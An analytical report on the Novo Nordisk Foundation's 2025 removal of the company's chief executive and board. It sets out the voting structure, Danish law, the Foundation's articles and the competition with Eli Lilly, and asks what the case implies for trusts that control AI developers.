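# How Novo Nordisk's foundation owner replaced its chief executive and board in 2025, and what this implies for trusts over AI developers

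## The company, its owner and the competition in obesity drugs

Novo Nordisk is a Danish drugmaker best known for the diabetes drug Ozempic and the obesity drug Wegovy. A charitable body, the Novo Nordisk Foundation, controls a large majority of its votes. Under pressure from the Foundation, the company announced a change of chief executive in May 2025, and in October the Foundation moved to replace more than half of the board. The company was losing the obesity-drug market to its American rival Eli Lilly, and the Foundation's chair thought the directors had been too slow to respond.

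The Foundation has no owners. It is an enterprise foundation, a self-governing body that controls a business and also gives money away, in this case mostly for medical research. It wholly owns Novo Holdings, an investment company that manages its assets, including its shares in the drug company Novo Nordisk. According to Novo Nordisk's announcement of 16 May (Novo Nordisk, 2025), Novo Holdings held 28% of the share capital and 77% of the votes. The two figures differ because Novo Nordisk has two classes of shares with unequal voting rights.

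During 2025 the Foundation's board made the decisions, and Novo Holdings held the votes needed to carry them out. Lars Rebien Sørensen had chaired both since 2018 and had been Novo Nordisk's chief executive from 2000 to 2016.

Thomsen (2016), in *Foundation Ownership at Novo Nordisk*, traces the ownership structure to two rival insulin makers. August Krogh, a Nobel laureate in physiology, founded Nordisk with two partners in 1923. Two brothers who had worked for Nordisk and for Krogh set up Novo shortly afterwards. Each business came to have its own foundation. The companies merged in 1989, as did the foundations, and a holding company followed in 1999.

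The case is relevant to AI governance because two leading AI developers have comparable arrangements. A non-profit foundation controls OpenAI, and at Anthropic a trust whose members have no financial stake can choose a majority of the directors. Supporters hope these bodies would stop or slow the development of a dangerous AI model even when that costs the company money. The events of 2025 are evidence that an owner of this general kind can overrule the directors of one of Europe's largest companies. But the Foundation used its control to make Novo Nordisk compete harder, so the case does not show that such an owner would restrain a company.

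### How Novo Nordisk came to lead

GLP-1 is a hormone that the gut releases after a meal. Drugs that imitate it lower blood sugar and reduce appetite, so medicines developed for diabetes turned out to treat obesity as well. Novo Nordisk's main GLP-1 drug is semaglutide, a weekly injection sold as Ozempic for type 2 diabetes and Wegovy for obesity. Eli Lilly's is tirzepatide, sold in the United States as Mounjaro for diabetes and Zepbound for obesity. Tirzepatide also imitates a second gut hormone, GIP. Both hormones are incretins, which is why Lilly reports its share of the "incretin" market.

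Novo Nordisk was first to the obesity market. Wegovy reached American patients in 2021, while the FDA, the US drug regulator, approved the rival drug Zepbound on 8 November 2023, according to Pharmaceutical Executive. Novo Nordisk profited greatly from this head start. Fortune (2024) reported that in 2023 the company's US sales grew by 50% and worldwide sales of Wegovy and Saxenda, its older obesity drug, rose by more than 150%.

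On 1 September 2023 Novo Nordisk passed the French luxury group LVMH to become Europe's most valuable company, worth almost $425 billion (Fortune, 2023). Its time at the top was a little less brief than news reports from late 2025 suggest. Novo Nordisk and LVMH competed for first place until the German software firm SAP overtook Novo Nordisk on 24 March 2025, according to *SAP topples Novo to become Europe’s most-valuable listed company* (Ren, 2025). The drugmaker regained the position for a time that June, according to *Novo Nordisk overtakes SAP as Europe’s most valuable company* (Pham, 2025). By then the Foundation had already pushed for a new chief executive.

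### Shortages, copies and direct sales

For much of its head start, Novo Nordisk could not make enough of the drug. ALBME's *FDA Declaratory Order* (2025), a notice from Alabama's medical licensing board, dates the start of the US shortage to March 2022 for Wegovy and August 2022 for Ozempic. The shortage ended on 21 February 2025, when the FDA determined that the company could meet current and projected national demand. Tirzepatide also ran short in 2022, but Lilly's shortage ended sooner. The FDA (2026) first declared it over in October 2024 and, after a court case led the agency to reconsider, confirmed the decision that December.

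The shortage also allowed compounders to build a business on cheap copies of semaglutide, which was on the FDA's shortage list for almost three years. A compounding pharmacy mixes medicines itself, normally for patients whom the standard product does not suit. US law restricts it from making what is essentially a copy of an approved drug while that drug is commercially available. Larger compounders, called "outsourcing facilities", may make a near-identical copy only while the original is on the shortage list. After the shortage ended, the FDA gave pharmacies about two months to stop and outsourcing facilities about three, until 22 May 2025.

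Compounders were still in the market after the deadline, although PharmaVoice had described them as out of the way in early May, shortly before it. At the end of July Novo Nordisk (2025) complained that mass compounding had continued under the pretence of "personalisation", which means changing a copy slightly and presenting it as a product for one patient's needs. The FDA was still issuing warnings in April 2026, when it told compounders that adding vitamin B12 to semaglutide may not stop the product from being a copy.

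Novo Nordisk put compounded copies first among its reasons for weak US Wegovy sales, but it relied on its own market research and had an obvious interest in blaming lawbreakers rather than its own management. Compounders also copied Lilly's drug, tirzepatide, and Lilly's sales still soared. The copies can explain why Wegovy sales fell short of plan, but they don't explain well why patients who bought a branded drug increasingly bought Lilly's.

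Lilly was also quicker to sell straight to patients. Many American insurers do not cover obesity drugs, and both companies' products had a list price of roughly $1,000 a month. Through its LillyDirect service, Lilly offered patients who paid for themselves Zepbound in vials, without an injector pen, for $349 to $599 a month. Novo Nordisk opened its equivalent, NovoCare Pharmacy, in March 2025 and was soon offering Wegovy at $499. It signed up the telehealth company Ro in late April or early May, about six months after Lilly had.

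Self-paying patients account for a larger share of US prescriptions for Eli Lilly's Zepbound than for Novo Nordisk's Wegovy. Lilly's second-quarter *Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) puts vials for these patients at about 20% of US Zepbound prescriptions and more than 35% of new ones. Novo Nordisk's *Financial report for the period 1 January 2025 to 30 June 2025* (2025) gives around 280,000 US Wegovy prescriptions a week. About a tenth of these are self-paid, with some 10,000 through NovoCare and another 17,000 from patients paying cash at ordinary pharmacies.

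Novo Nordisk did win one large contest over insurance coverage. From 1 July 2025, Wegovy was the only GLP-1 drug for obesity on the standard coverage list of CVS, which manages drug benefits for insurers and employers. Lilly admitted that the exclusion hurt Zepbound prescriptions that month, but it still raised its revenue forecast for the year.

### The trials

One reason for Novo Nordisk's commercial problems was that patients lost more weight on Lilly's drug, tirzepatide. Separate trials had suggested this for years. *Pharmacotherapy for chronic obesity management* summarises one of them, SURMOUNT-1, in which researchers assigned 2,539 people with obesity, or overweight and a related illness, to one of three doses of tirzepatide or to placebo. After 72 weeks, those on the highest dose had lost 20.9% of their body weight, against 3.1% on placebo. A similar trial of Novo Nordisk's semaglutide,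 published in 2021, had reported a loss of 14.9% after 68 weeks. Comparisons between separate trials are unreliable, however, because the participants differ.

Lilly paid for SURMOUNT-5, a trial that directly compared its drug tirzepatide with Novo Nordisk's semaglutide. The 751 participants were adults without diabetes who had obesity, or who were overweight and had a related illness. The trial ran at 32 sites in the US and Puerto Rico from April 2023 to November 2024, according to the American College of Cardiology's *SURMOUNT-5* (2025). Half the participants received tirzepatide and half semaglutide, each at the highest dose they could tolerate, and everyone had counselling on diet and exercise. After 72 weeks, the tirzepatide group had lost an average of 20.2% of their weight (22.8 kg) and the semaglutide group 13.7% (15.0 kg).

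The gap was wider for larger weight losses. In Eli Lilly's *Zepbound (tirzepatide) showed superior weight loss over Wegovy (semaglutide)* (2025), 31.6% of people on tirzepatide lost at least a quarter of their weight, compared with 16.1% on semaglutide. Fewer people on tirzepatide stopped treatment because of side effects (6.1% against 8.0%), but the trial was too small to compare safety properly.

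The result calls for the usual caution because Lilly sponsored the trial, participants knew which drug they were taking, and the lead investigator, Louis Aronne, was a paid adviser to both companies. But Aronne said in Weill Cornell Medicine's *Head-to-Head Trial Compares Weight Loss Drugs* that the results were almost identical to those of the earlier separate trials, including the one in which Novo Nordisk's own drug had done well. Bias seems unlikely to explain a gap of that size.

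Lilly released the main result on 4 December 2024. Novo Nordisk's answer was supposed to be CagriSema, a weekly injection that combines semaglutide with cagrilintide, which imitates another appetite-reducing hormone, amylin. Novo Nordisk reported the first large CagriSema trial, REDEFINE 1, on 20 December in *CagriSema demonstrates superior weight loss in adults with obesity or overweight* (2024). The trial randomly assigned 3,417 people with obesity, or overweight and a related illness, to CagriSema, either ingredient alone or placebo, and followed them for 68 weeks.

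| Treatment | Weight loss if everyone had kept to the treatment | Weight loss whether or not they kept to it | Share on the highest dose at 68 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CagriSema | 22.7% | 20.4% | 57.3% |
| Semaglutide alone | 16.1% | 14.9% | 70.2% |
| Cagrilintide alone | 11.8% | 11.5% | 82.5% |
| Placebo | 2.3% | 3.0% | not applicable |

By ordinary standards this was a success, because the combination beat placebo and both of its ingredients. But the company had led people to expect a weight loss of at least 25%, as HCPLive's *CagriSema Achieves 22.7% Weight Loss in Phase 3 REDEFINE 1 Trial* noted. The 20.4% figure is the one comparable with SURMOUNT-5's result, because both include people who stopped taking the drug. On that measure, Novo Nordisk's next product looked about as good as the one Lilly was already selling. The Pharma Letter's *Novo Nordisk touts CagriSema success, but results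 miss expectations* (2024) described the results as a disappointment, and the shares fell 19% that day, to 601.30 kroner.

The protocol let patients adjust their dose, and the last column of the table shows that little more than half of the CagriSema group were on the full dose at the end. Novo Nordisk argued that the drug could produce more weight loss and later started another trial, REDEFINE 11, to test this. In the meantime, it had a second disappointment with REDEFINE 2, a 68-week comparison of CagriSema with placebo in 1,206 people who also had type 2 diabetes. The trial met its main goal in March 2025, according to Novo Nordisk's *CagriSema demonstrates superior weight loss in adults with obesity or overweight* (2025), but the Irish Times' *SAP leapfrogs Novo Nordisk to become Europe’s most valuable company* (2025) described the results as worse than expected.

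### Market share, forecasts and the share price

Lilly overtook Novo Nordisk in the US in the first quarter of 2025, with 53% of the market for these drugs across diabetes and obesity. Its share rose to more than 57% in the second quarter, its fourth quarterly gain in a row, so Novo Nordisk had begun losing share by the second half of 2024. By the first quarter of 2026, Lilly had just over 60% and Novo Nordisk had 39.4%, BioPharma Dive reported.

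Novo Nordisk's own report for the first half of 2025 still shows the company ahead, with 51.1% of the US volume, but that figure covers the twelve months to May 2025 and so is slow to reflect recent changes. The report's US prescription figures for diabetes GLP-1 drugs are more informative. The company had 46.5% of monthly prescriptions but only 40.1% of those for patients new to a brand. Outside the US, its share of diabetes GLP-1 sales fell from 73.6% to 61.8% in a year, though those data count all tirzepatide as a diabetes drug, even when people take it to lose weight.

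The company was still growing. In the first half of 2025 its sales rose by 18% and its operating profit by 29% at constant exchange rates, with some help from one-off items, and Wegovy sales rose by 78%. But it cut its forecast of sales growth for the year twice, to 13–21% in May and to 8–14% on 29 July. In July it also lowered its forecast of operating profit growth from 16–24% to 10–16%. It blamed copies, competition and a market that was expanding more slowly than it had assumed.

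Novo Nordisk cut its 2025 guidance in July, on the day it named its new chief executive. The shares closed down 21.7% at 346.9 kroner (Barrie, 2025, *Novo Nordisk shares plummet as 2025 guidance is cut, overshadowing new CEO*). That was 42% below the price they had dropped to after the CagriSema result seven months before. By 21 October, when the Foundation's plan for the board became public, the shares had lost 56% in twelve months (Hipwell and Parker, 2025, *Novo chairman to step down in board rift over pace of change*). Competition from Lilly and President Trump's pressure for lower drug prices both contributed to the fall. Trump had talked of Ozempic at $150 a month.

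### The Catalent purchase

The Foundation's side of the group had used its money once before to help Novo Nordisk compete with Lilly. In February 2024 Novo Holdings agreed to buy Catalent, an American company that manufactures drugs for other firms, and to sell three of Catalent's plants to Novo Nordisk. The plants, in Italy, Belgium and Indiana, do "fill-finish" work, which means putting finished medicine into the containers patients use, under sterile conditions. Novo Nordisk wanted more filling capacity, and the deal gave it three suitable plants without having to buy a company with nearly fifty.

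Novo Holdings completed the purchase on 18 December 2024 for about $16.5 billion including debt (Novo Holdings, 2024). It was the largest investment Novo Holdings had ever made. Novo Nordisk paid $11 billion for its three plants, mostly with borrowed money. Because the two companies were closely related, Novo Nordisk's board obtained an opinion from the investment bank Evercore that the price was fair (Novo Nordisk, 2024).

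The deal came late as a response to the shortage. The company expected the extra filling capacity to arrive gradually from 2026, but the FDA declared that the shortage had ended two months after the purchase closed. In July 2025, Novo Nordisk still expected the acquired plants to reduce that year's profit growth by several percentage points.

The Catalent plants added more than 3,000 people to a workforce that was already growing fast. It rose from about 69,300 full-time equivalents in June 2024 to 78,400 a year later. In September 2025 the company announced 9,000 job cuts, and a month later Sørensen faulted the board for letting the company expand too far. Novo Holdings had bought the Catalent plants while he was its chair, though he may not have had them in mind when he criticized the board.

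### Main events, May 2025 to March 2026

- 16 May 2025: Novo Nordisk announces that its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, will step down, and Sørensen starts attending board meetings as an observer, without a vote.
- 29 July 2025: The company names Maziar Mike Doustdar, its head of international operations, as the next chief executive and cuts its forecasts for the year.
- 7 August 2025: Doustdar takes over.
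- September 2025: The company announces 9,000 job cuts.
- 21 October 2025: The Foundation proposes a new board with Sørensen as chair, and the current chair, Helge Lund, and six other directors say they will not stand again.
- 14 November 2025: Shareholders elect the new board at an extraordinary general meeting, one called between the annual ones.
- March 2026: The annual general meeting takes up the Foundation's remaining nominations to the board.

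## How the Foundation controls Novo Nordisk and what it is obliged to do

The Foundation's power over Novo Nordisk comes from its shares rather than its charitable status, so a family or an investment fund with the same shares could also replace the directors. But the Foundation's articles limit what it may do with its shares and set purposes that its board has to serve.

### Votes and capital

Novo Nordisk's B shares trade in Copenhagen and New York. Novo Holdings owns all of the A shares, which are not publicly traded and carry ten times as many votes as B shares of the same nominal value.

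Let *a* be the fraction of the company's capital that consists of A shares, and *b* the fraction that Novo Holdings owns in B shares. If each unit of B capital has one vote, the A shares have 10*a* votes and all the B shares together have 1 − *a*. That makes 1 + 9*a* votes in total, of which Novo Holdings has 10*a* + *b*. Its share of the votes is therefore:

(10*a* + *b*) / (1 + 9*a*)

Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance* gives *a* as 24.07% and *b* as 3.98% in November 2024. By the formula, the Foundation therefore has 2.447 / 3.166, or 77.3%, of the votes with 28% of the capital.

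| Holding | Nominal value (DKK million) | Share of capital | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novo Holdings' A shares | 107.5 | 24.07% | 76.02% |
| Novo Holdings' B shares | 17.8 | 3.98% | 1.26% |
| All other B shares | 321.3 | 71.95% | 22.72% |

The figures had hardly changed a year later. Novo Nordisk's *Shares and Voting rights per 21 October 2025* (2025), issued for the extraordinary general meeting, lists the same totals for both share classes. The company owned 21.5 million of the B shares, which it cannot vote. Excluding them raises Novo Holdings' share of the votes slightly, to 77.4%. Novo Holdings' *Fact Sheet* still lists its holding at the end of 2025 as 28.1% of the shares and 77.3% of the votes.

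Nearly all of the control comes from the A shares. Novo Holdings could sell every B share it owns and keep 76% of the votes, and it would still have a majority as long as *a* was above one eleventh, or about 9%. Novo Nordisk could triple the number of its B shares and the A shares would still carry a majority of the votes, so the Foundation does not need to keep buying shares to stay in control.

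### What a majority of the votes allows

Under the Danish Companies Act, shareholders decide most matters by a simple majority of votes, and the candidates with the most votes win elections (Danish Business Authority, 2023). Novo Holdings can therefore choose every director whom the shareholders elect. A board normally picks its own chair under the Act, but Novo Nordisk's articles of association require shareholders to elect the chair and vice chair directly (Novo Nordisk, 2020), so Novo Holdings can choose them too.

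Directors serve one-year terms, but under the Act, whoever elected a director can remove that director at any time. Shareholders with at least 5% of the capital can demand an extraordinary general meeting. The board must call it within two weeks of the request and give three to five weeks' notice. An owner in the Foundation's position could therefore have a new board in place three to seven weeks after requesting a meeting.

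The Foundation can fill only two thirds of the seats on Novo Nordisk's board, but this does little to restrain it because the board decides by simple majority. Employees in Denmark have a right to elect half as many directors as the shareholders do, and only the employees can remove those directors. Since March 2026 the board has had eight directors elected by shareholders and four elected by employees.

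The more important limit is that shareholders do not manage the company. The board sets strategy and appoints and directs the executives, who run the business day to day. The Foundation therefore cannot itself dismiss the chief executive or tell him what to do. It has to persuade the directors or replace them with people who agree with it.

A majority owner could try to settle a particular business decision by a shareholder vote, though its right to do so is arguable. The company's articles give the general meeting "ultimate authority", and the Act requires directors to disregard a shareholders' resolution if it is invalid, unlawful or contrary to the articles, which suggests they should normally respect a lawful one. Electing new directors is safer, since nobody disputes the owner's right to do that.

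Changing the company's articles is harder, because an amendment needs two thirds of the votes cast and two thirds of the capital represented at the meeting. Novo Holdings easily meets the first condition, but with 28% of the capital it can meet the second alone only if no more than about 42% of the capital is represented. If 70% were represented, it would need the support of about 44% of the other capital at the meeting. But it can block any amendment by itself, because the minority shareholders have only about 23% of the votes.

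So the Foundation can veto changes to the company's articles, but its only power over the business itself is to make appointments. For example, it has no right to block a drug launch or the building of a factory.

### The Foundation's articles

Enterprise foundations are an established form of ownership in Denmark. *Justerede anbefalinger for god fondsledelse 2025* (2025), an article on governance recommendations for these foundations, lists Mærsk, Lego, Danfoss and Grundfos among the companies they own. The Danish act on enterprise foundations (Retsinformation, *Bekendtgørelse af lov om erhvervsdrivende fonde*) requires the founder to give up the assets irrevocably and the board to serve only the foundation's purposes and interests.

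Unlike an ordinary company, the Novo Nordisk Foundation has no shareholders who can vote out its board, so the purposes in its articles matter more. It adopted its current articles on 24 September 2024.

Article 2 sets out four objects. The first is to give a "stable basis" to the business and research of Novo Nordisk, the enzyme maker Novonesis (which the Foundation also controls), and other companies in which Novo Holdings may acquire a large interest. The other three are charitable: medical research, research-hospital work on diabetes in Denmark, and other scientific, humanitarian and social purposes.

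The article lists the business first but does not state that it outranks the charity, and Novo Nordisk describes the two as a "dual objective". In practice, the other articles favour the business. A board that put charity first might decide it could do more good by selling the whole stake and spending the money on research, but Article 4 forbids that.

The articles do not define "stable basis" either. A cautious board could take it to mean that the company should survive and keep its research going, but the Foundation has taken it to mean much more. According to the 2020 version of the Novo Nordisk Foundation's governance page, *Foundation Governance*, its aims as an owner include that both companies must be "global leaders in their respective fields" and earn competitive long-term returns. Novo Holdings' own objects include a financial purpose. According to the current page, *Foundation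 governance*, Novo Holdings must use its voting rights to ensure that the Foundation receives "a satisfactory financial return".

**Article 3** protects the scope of the companies' business. The Foundation must vote against any proposal to narrow the objects clause of Novo Nordisk, Novonesis or Novo Holdings unless two thirds of its own board and the Danish authorities have approved it. The Foundation's board has ten members, so seven would have to agree if all voted.

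**Article 4** bars the Foundation from ever selling its shares in Novo Holdings and requires it to prevent Novo Holdings from selling A shares in either company. The Foundation may trade B shares freely as long as it tries to keep a material influence. The one exception is that the Foundation may give up its controlling interest if its board thinks this necessary to maintain and develop either company "as an internationally competitive business", but only in connection with a new share issue, a merger or something similar. Two thirds of the board must vote for it and the regulator must consent.

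The exception would apply if, for example, Novo Nordisk could survive only by merging with a larger drugmaker. The articles have no similar exception for safety or the public interest. The Foundation may give up control to keep a company competitive, but not because it believes someone else would run the company more responsibly.

Article 14 requires a unanimous board to change the Foundation's objects or to dissolve it. Other amendments need a two-thirds majority. Under the act on enterprise foundations, every amendment also needs the regulator's permission. To permit a change to the objects, the regulator must have the consent of Civilstyrelsen, a second state agency. The authorities can also change a provision on their own initiative, after negotiating with the board, if it has become unworkable or clearly unsuitable.

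### Who chooses the Foundation's board

The Foundation's board largely chooses its own members. The articles provide for seven of the ten members, who elect new members of their group by a two-thirds majority (five votes). Employees of the Foundation's subsidiaries elect the other three, who have no say in choosing the seven. The act also bars a subsidiary's management from appointing members of the parent foundation's board, so Novo Nordisk's directors cannot choose the people who supervise them.

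Members serve for one year and can stand again until they turn 75. The Danish recommendations favour terms of two to four years, but the Foundation has kept to one year since 2004, with official approval. It says annual terms make it easier to coordinate succession across the group's boards. As a side effect, a member who falls out with the others can lose the seat within a year.

The Foundation's board controls Novo Nordisk through Novo Holdings. It acts as the general meeting of Novo Holdings and elects the directors there, and Novo Holdings then votes its shares in Novo Nordisk. The boards of the Foundation and Novo Holdings overlap. Sørensen chaired both for most of 2025, and Steen Riisgaard sat on the Foundation's board and was vice chair of Novo Holdings.

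The Foundation's board makes most decisions by a majority of the members present, and the chair has the casting vote. At a full meeting of ten, five votes are enough if one is the chair's, so only a few people need to agree for the Foundation to act against the board of one of Europe's largest companies. No outside body elects the Foundation's board members, and the regulator can remove them only on narrow grounds such as bankruptcy, misconduct or unfitness.

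By the board's own account, three of the seven members it elects are not independent: Sørensen, Riisgaard and Lars Green. Green spent more than 25 years at Novo Nordisk and became chair of Novo Holdings in November 2025. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* classes the other four as independent. They include a professor of cardiovascular medicine, a professor of biotechnology and a former technology executive.

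Self-election protects the Foundation from outside pressure, because an activist investor cannot buy its way onto the board and a government cannot easily appoint its own candidates. It also means a board with a particular view of the company's interests will tend to elect people who share it. People who have spent their careers in the drug industry are well placed to notice that a drugmaker is losing to its rival, but they may be less inclined to ask whether it should be competing at all.

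### The Foundation's financial interest

The fall in Novo Nordisk's share price cost the Foundation a great deal on paper. Novo Holdings owns about 1.075 billion A shares and about 178 million B shares, the latter calculated from the nominal value in Novo Nordisk's *Ownership and share model*, for a total of roughly 1.252 billion. If the A shares, which have no market price, are valued at the price of the B shares, each fall of 100 kroner in that price reduces the value of the stake by about DKK 125 billion.

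Between the close on 20 December 2024 and the close on 29 July 2025, the shares fell from 601.30 to 346.9 kroner, or by 254.4 kroner each:

254.4 × 1.252 billion ≈ DKK 319 billion

The Foundation awarded grants of DKK 10.9 billion in 2025, so the loss equalled about 29 years of grants at that rate. The fall on 29 July alone cost about DKK 120 billion, or 11 years of grants. The total loss rises to nearly DKK 500 billion if it includes the 19% drop on 20 December, after the CagriSema result.

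The Foundation suffered less than these figures suggest. It cannot sell the A shares, so their price matters less to it than to an ordinary investor. Its grants depend more on dividends, and Novo Holdings received DKK 15.4 billion of these from Novo Nordisk and Novonesis in 2025, up from DKK 13.0 billion in 2024. At the annual general meeting in March 2026, Novo Nordisk's shareholders approved a total dividend for 2025 of DKK 11.70 a share (Novo Nordisk, 2026). Novo Holdings' share of that is about DKK 14.7 billion, more than the Foundation's grants for the year. Novo Nordisk set an interim dividend of DKK 3.75 a share for August 2026, the same as a year earlier.

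Novo Holdings' net profit fell from DKK 53 billion in 2024 to DKK 17 billion in 2025, mostly because its investments other than Novo Nordisk returned less. Profit also fell because Novo Holdings gained nothing from selling Novo Nordisk shares in 2025, compared with DKK 10.1 billion in 2024.

The Foundation also has a large reserve through Novo Holdings, which managed DKK 238 billion of investments outside the two companies at the end of 2025. That would cover about 22 years of grants at the 2025 level even if the investments earned nothing. The Foundation could have kept up its grants through a long slump at Novo Nordisk, so a shortage of money for charity can hardly explain why it acted so quickly.

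The Foundation still has a strong interest in Novo Nordisk's success. The stakes in Novo Nordisk and Novonesis were worth DKK 456 billion at the end of 2025, about two thirds of the assets Novo Holdings managed. Dividends from the two companies have made up about half of Novo Holdings' results over the past ten years, and almost three quarters of its income and investment return in 2025.

Seven of the ten members of the Foundation's board, including Sørensen and all three employee representatives, also have a personal interest in Novo Nordisk's results because they own its shares. Their fees are fixed regardless of those results.

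### What the rules would allow if the Foundation wanted restraint

Suppose the Foundation came to believe that one of Novo Nordisk's best-selling drugs was dangerous and wanted the company to suspend sales while researchers investigated. The articles would be less of an obstacle than they first appear.

Article 3 covers proposals to narrow a company's objects clause, so it would not apply to a temporary halt, which leaves the clause unchanged. Novo Nordisk's objects are to research, manufacture and sell "pharmaceutical, medical and technical products and services". These are so broad that the company could stop selling a drug for years, or for good, and still be pursuing them. The Foundation would not need a two-thirds vote of its board or the regulator's approval under that article.

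The Foundation would need directors willing to order the halt. If the existing board refused, the Foundation could call a meeting and elect another one, on the same timetable as any other change of board. The new directors would have their own duties under the Companies Act. They may not enter into a transaction that clearly gives some shareholders, or anyone else, an undue advantage over the other shareholders or the company. A halt would cost all shareholders in proportion to their holdings, so minority shareholders would struggle to argue that the Foundation was enriching itself at their expense. They could still argue that the directors were sacrificing the company for the benefit of outsiders.

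The Foundation's own board would face a similar difficulty. It must serve only the Foundation's purposes, so it would have to explain how a halt helped to provide a "stable basis" for Novo Nordisk. This would be easy if the drug exposed the company to ruinous lawsuits or the loss of its licences, but much harder if the drug harmed people while the company went on making money. The board might then appeal to the "humanitarian and social purposes" in Article 2, but the Foundation treats those as purposes for its grants, and using them to justify a costly vote at Novo Nordisk would require a new and doubtful reading of the article.

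The size of the halt also affects whether the board needs the regulator's consent. The act on enterprise foundations requires consent for extraordinary steps that could make it impossible to comply with the articles or could endanger the Foundation's existence. Suspending one product for a few months would probably not require consent, but closing most of Novo Nordisk's business might.

A permanent commitment would be far more difficult. If the Foundation wanted Novo Nordisk's objects clause to say that the company would never make a certain kind of product, Article 3 would apply, and the authorities and two thirds of the Foundation's board would have to approve. The proposal would then need two thirds of the capital represented at the company's general meeting. If the meeting were well attended, some of those votes would have to come from investors who stood to lose money by the change.

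The alternative is to add restraint to the Foundation's own stated purposes, but a single board member or either of the two state agencies could block that.

The Foundation can therefore bring about a halt in sales fairly easily, but cannot easily make it last. The halt would depend on the directors the Foundation had elected, and a later majority on the Foundation's board could replace them just as quickly with directors who wanted to resume sales.

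## How the chief executive was removed

On 7 May 2025 Novo Nordisk cut its forecasts for the year, and its managers told investors how they planned to recover. Nine days later the company announced that Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, the chief executive who had led that effort, would leave. Jørgensen had joined in 1991 and become chief executive in January 2017. Sales and profits had almost tripled under him, and so had the share price, even after its fall.

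### The announcement of 16 May

Novo Nordisk described Jørgensen's departure as a "mutual agreement" between him and the board. It cited recent market challenges, the decline in its share price since mid-2024 and the Foundation's wishes. The Foundation's board had "initiated a dialogue" with the company's board about replacing Jørgensen sooner, and had asked for more representation on the company's board. Jørgensen and the company's board then "jointly concluded" that he should go.

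The Novo Nordisk Foundation's statement that day, *Lars Rebien Sørensen to join the board of directors of Novo Nordisk*, says the talks took place through the "chairmanships" of the two boards. This suggests they were between Sørensen, for the Foundation, and Helge Lund, the company's chair. Sørensen said the time was right for "a new profile as CEO", which is blunter than the company's version, in which the Foundation had wanted to discuss the merits of moving faster.

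Sørensen began attending the company's board meetings the same day, as an observer. He had no vote, but the Foundation he chaired could replace the directors. The plan was for shareholders to elect him a full director in March 2026, for two to three years. The Foundation already had representatives on the board, and a Goldman Sachs analyst asked why it needed another. Lund cited Sørensen's experience of the company and said he expected him to take part in all the board's business. Sørensen said the Foundation wanted to be "closer to the discussions".

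### A request with a majority behind it

Only the board can dismiss a chief executive, so shareholders did not vote and the Foundation had to ask the board to remove Jørgensen. Lund told analysts on a call on 16 May that the board had made the decision at a meeting that day. Økonomisk Ugebrev (2025), a Danish business weekly, has the full transcript.

Lund also said that the board had been working to a different timetable, which "did not call for an imminent change". By his account, the board changed its mind because of the Foundation's request. This is the best evidence that the Foundation caused the removal. The falling share price and the competition from Lilly were months old by then, and the board had not thought them a reason to hurry. The forecast cut was new, but Lund said the board fully supported the plans that came with it.

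The directors had a clear reason to agree. The Foundation controls most of the votes at the general meeting, as the company noted in its announcement right after reporting the Foundation's request. If the directors had refused, the Foundation could have elected others within weeks, and the new board could have dismissed Jørgensen anyway. A refusal would have kept him in office for another month or two and caused a public fight. The Foundation therefore did not need to use its appointment power, because the directors had good reason to think it would replace them if they refused.

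Lund, by contrast, said the board "takes full ownership" of the decision. He pointed out that most directors were independent and said they had considered the interests of all shareholders. He may have meant it, since the shares had halved in a year and a former chief executive of the company could have persuaded the directors on the merits. But he did not criticize Jørgensen, and each time an analyst asked for the reason, he cited the Foundation's wish.

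### Agreement or dismissal

Jørgensen gave his first account to Bloomberg on the day of the announcement. Kresge (2025), in *Ozempic CEO’s exit from Novo started with Teams call surprise*, reported that Jørgensen had joined a video call with Lund expecting a routine conversation, but Lund in effect told him to go. In-person meetings followed over a little more than a day. Jørgensen called his removal "part of the game" and said he had always felt strong support from the board and knew of no unresolved disagreement with it.

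He was less diplomatic later. Jyllands-Posten's *Han blev fyret en søndag og tog et års tænkepause* (2026), published on his sixtieth birthday, reports that he received a text message on a Sunday and then lost his job in a phone call from his home office. The last Sunday before the announcement was 11 May. If that was the day, Lund told him five days before the board meeting at which, according to Lund, the directors decided, and the meeting would only have made the dismissal official.

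The two accounts differ on the kind of call, though a Sunday text could easily have led to the video call in the first. Jørgensen does not offer to leave in either account. The first dates from when he was still running the company and had good reason to be polite. The second does not seem to come from a grudge, because Schmidt, Vestergaard and Frovst (2026) reported in *Fruergaard forsvarer ny Novo-kurs* that he defended his successor's plans at a Novo Nordisk staff meeting in September 2026.

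Most journalists did not accept the official wording. The Irish Times ran a Financial Times report under the title *Novo Nordisk ousts boss as Ozempic maker battles profit slump* (2025), and Jacobsen and Fick of Reuters wrote of an "abrupt removal" by the company and the Foundation. In the Danish press, *Fruergaard* (Veile, 2026) used the word for "dismissed", and *Tidligere Novo-topchef løfter sløret* (Mortensen, 2026) used the word for "fired". Their wording adds little evidence, because the reporters were mostly interpreting the same announcement.

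The documents and Jørgensen's own words show that the Foundation raised the issue of succession, that the board had planned for it to happen later, and that the news surprised him. It is a fairly safe inference that the board would otherwise have kept him for the time being. It is less certain that the directors gave way because they feared for their seats. Neither side has published what Sørensen said to Lund, so outsiders cannot tell whether he made a threat or set a deadline. "Mutual agreement" may be accurate in the narrow sense that Jørgensen accepted the terms and stayed for another twelve weeks.

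### What the removal was meant to achieve

Lund repeatedly told analysts that the strategy was unchanged, and many could not see why the company was then replacing its chief executive. Carsten Lønborg Madsen of Danske Bank objected that a chief executive does not control the share price, and that Novo Nordisk was normally patient when it thought it was on the right track. Peter Verdult of BNP Paribas asked whether the board had stopped believing in a plan management had presented a week earlier. Seamus Fernandez of Guggenheim said a candidate for the job should worry about losing it if the shares fell another 30%, and that the company was more reactive to a single shareholder than he would have expected.

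Evan Seigerman of BMO Capital Markets thought a new chief executive would change little without a new strategy, according to BioSpace's *With Novo CEO’s Sudden Exit, Analysts Worry ‘There’s Something Pretty Wrong Here’*. He also traced part of the problem to 2024, when Novo Nordisk held back starter doses of Wegovy. Doctors whose patients couldn't find the drug began to prescribe Zepbound and, in his view, stuck with it. If he was right, no successor could repair all of the damage. The shares fell 4.4% after the announcement, though one fund manager with a small holding told Bloomberg they were cheap enough to keep.

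Ten days later, The Irish Times' commentary *Ousted Novo Nordisk CEO pays for investors' inflated hopes* (2025) said the chief executive was removed for disappointing the stock market. The Foundation did name the share price as a reason, but the price itself mattered less to it than to most owners. More likely, it saw the fall as a sign that the company was losing to Lilly and that the people in charge were not responding fast enough.

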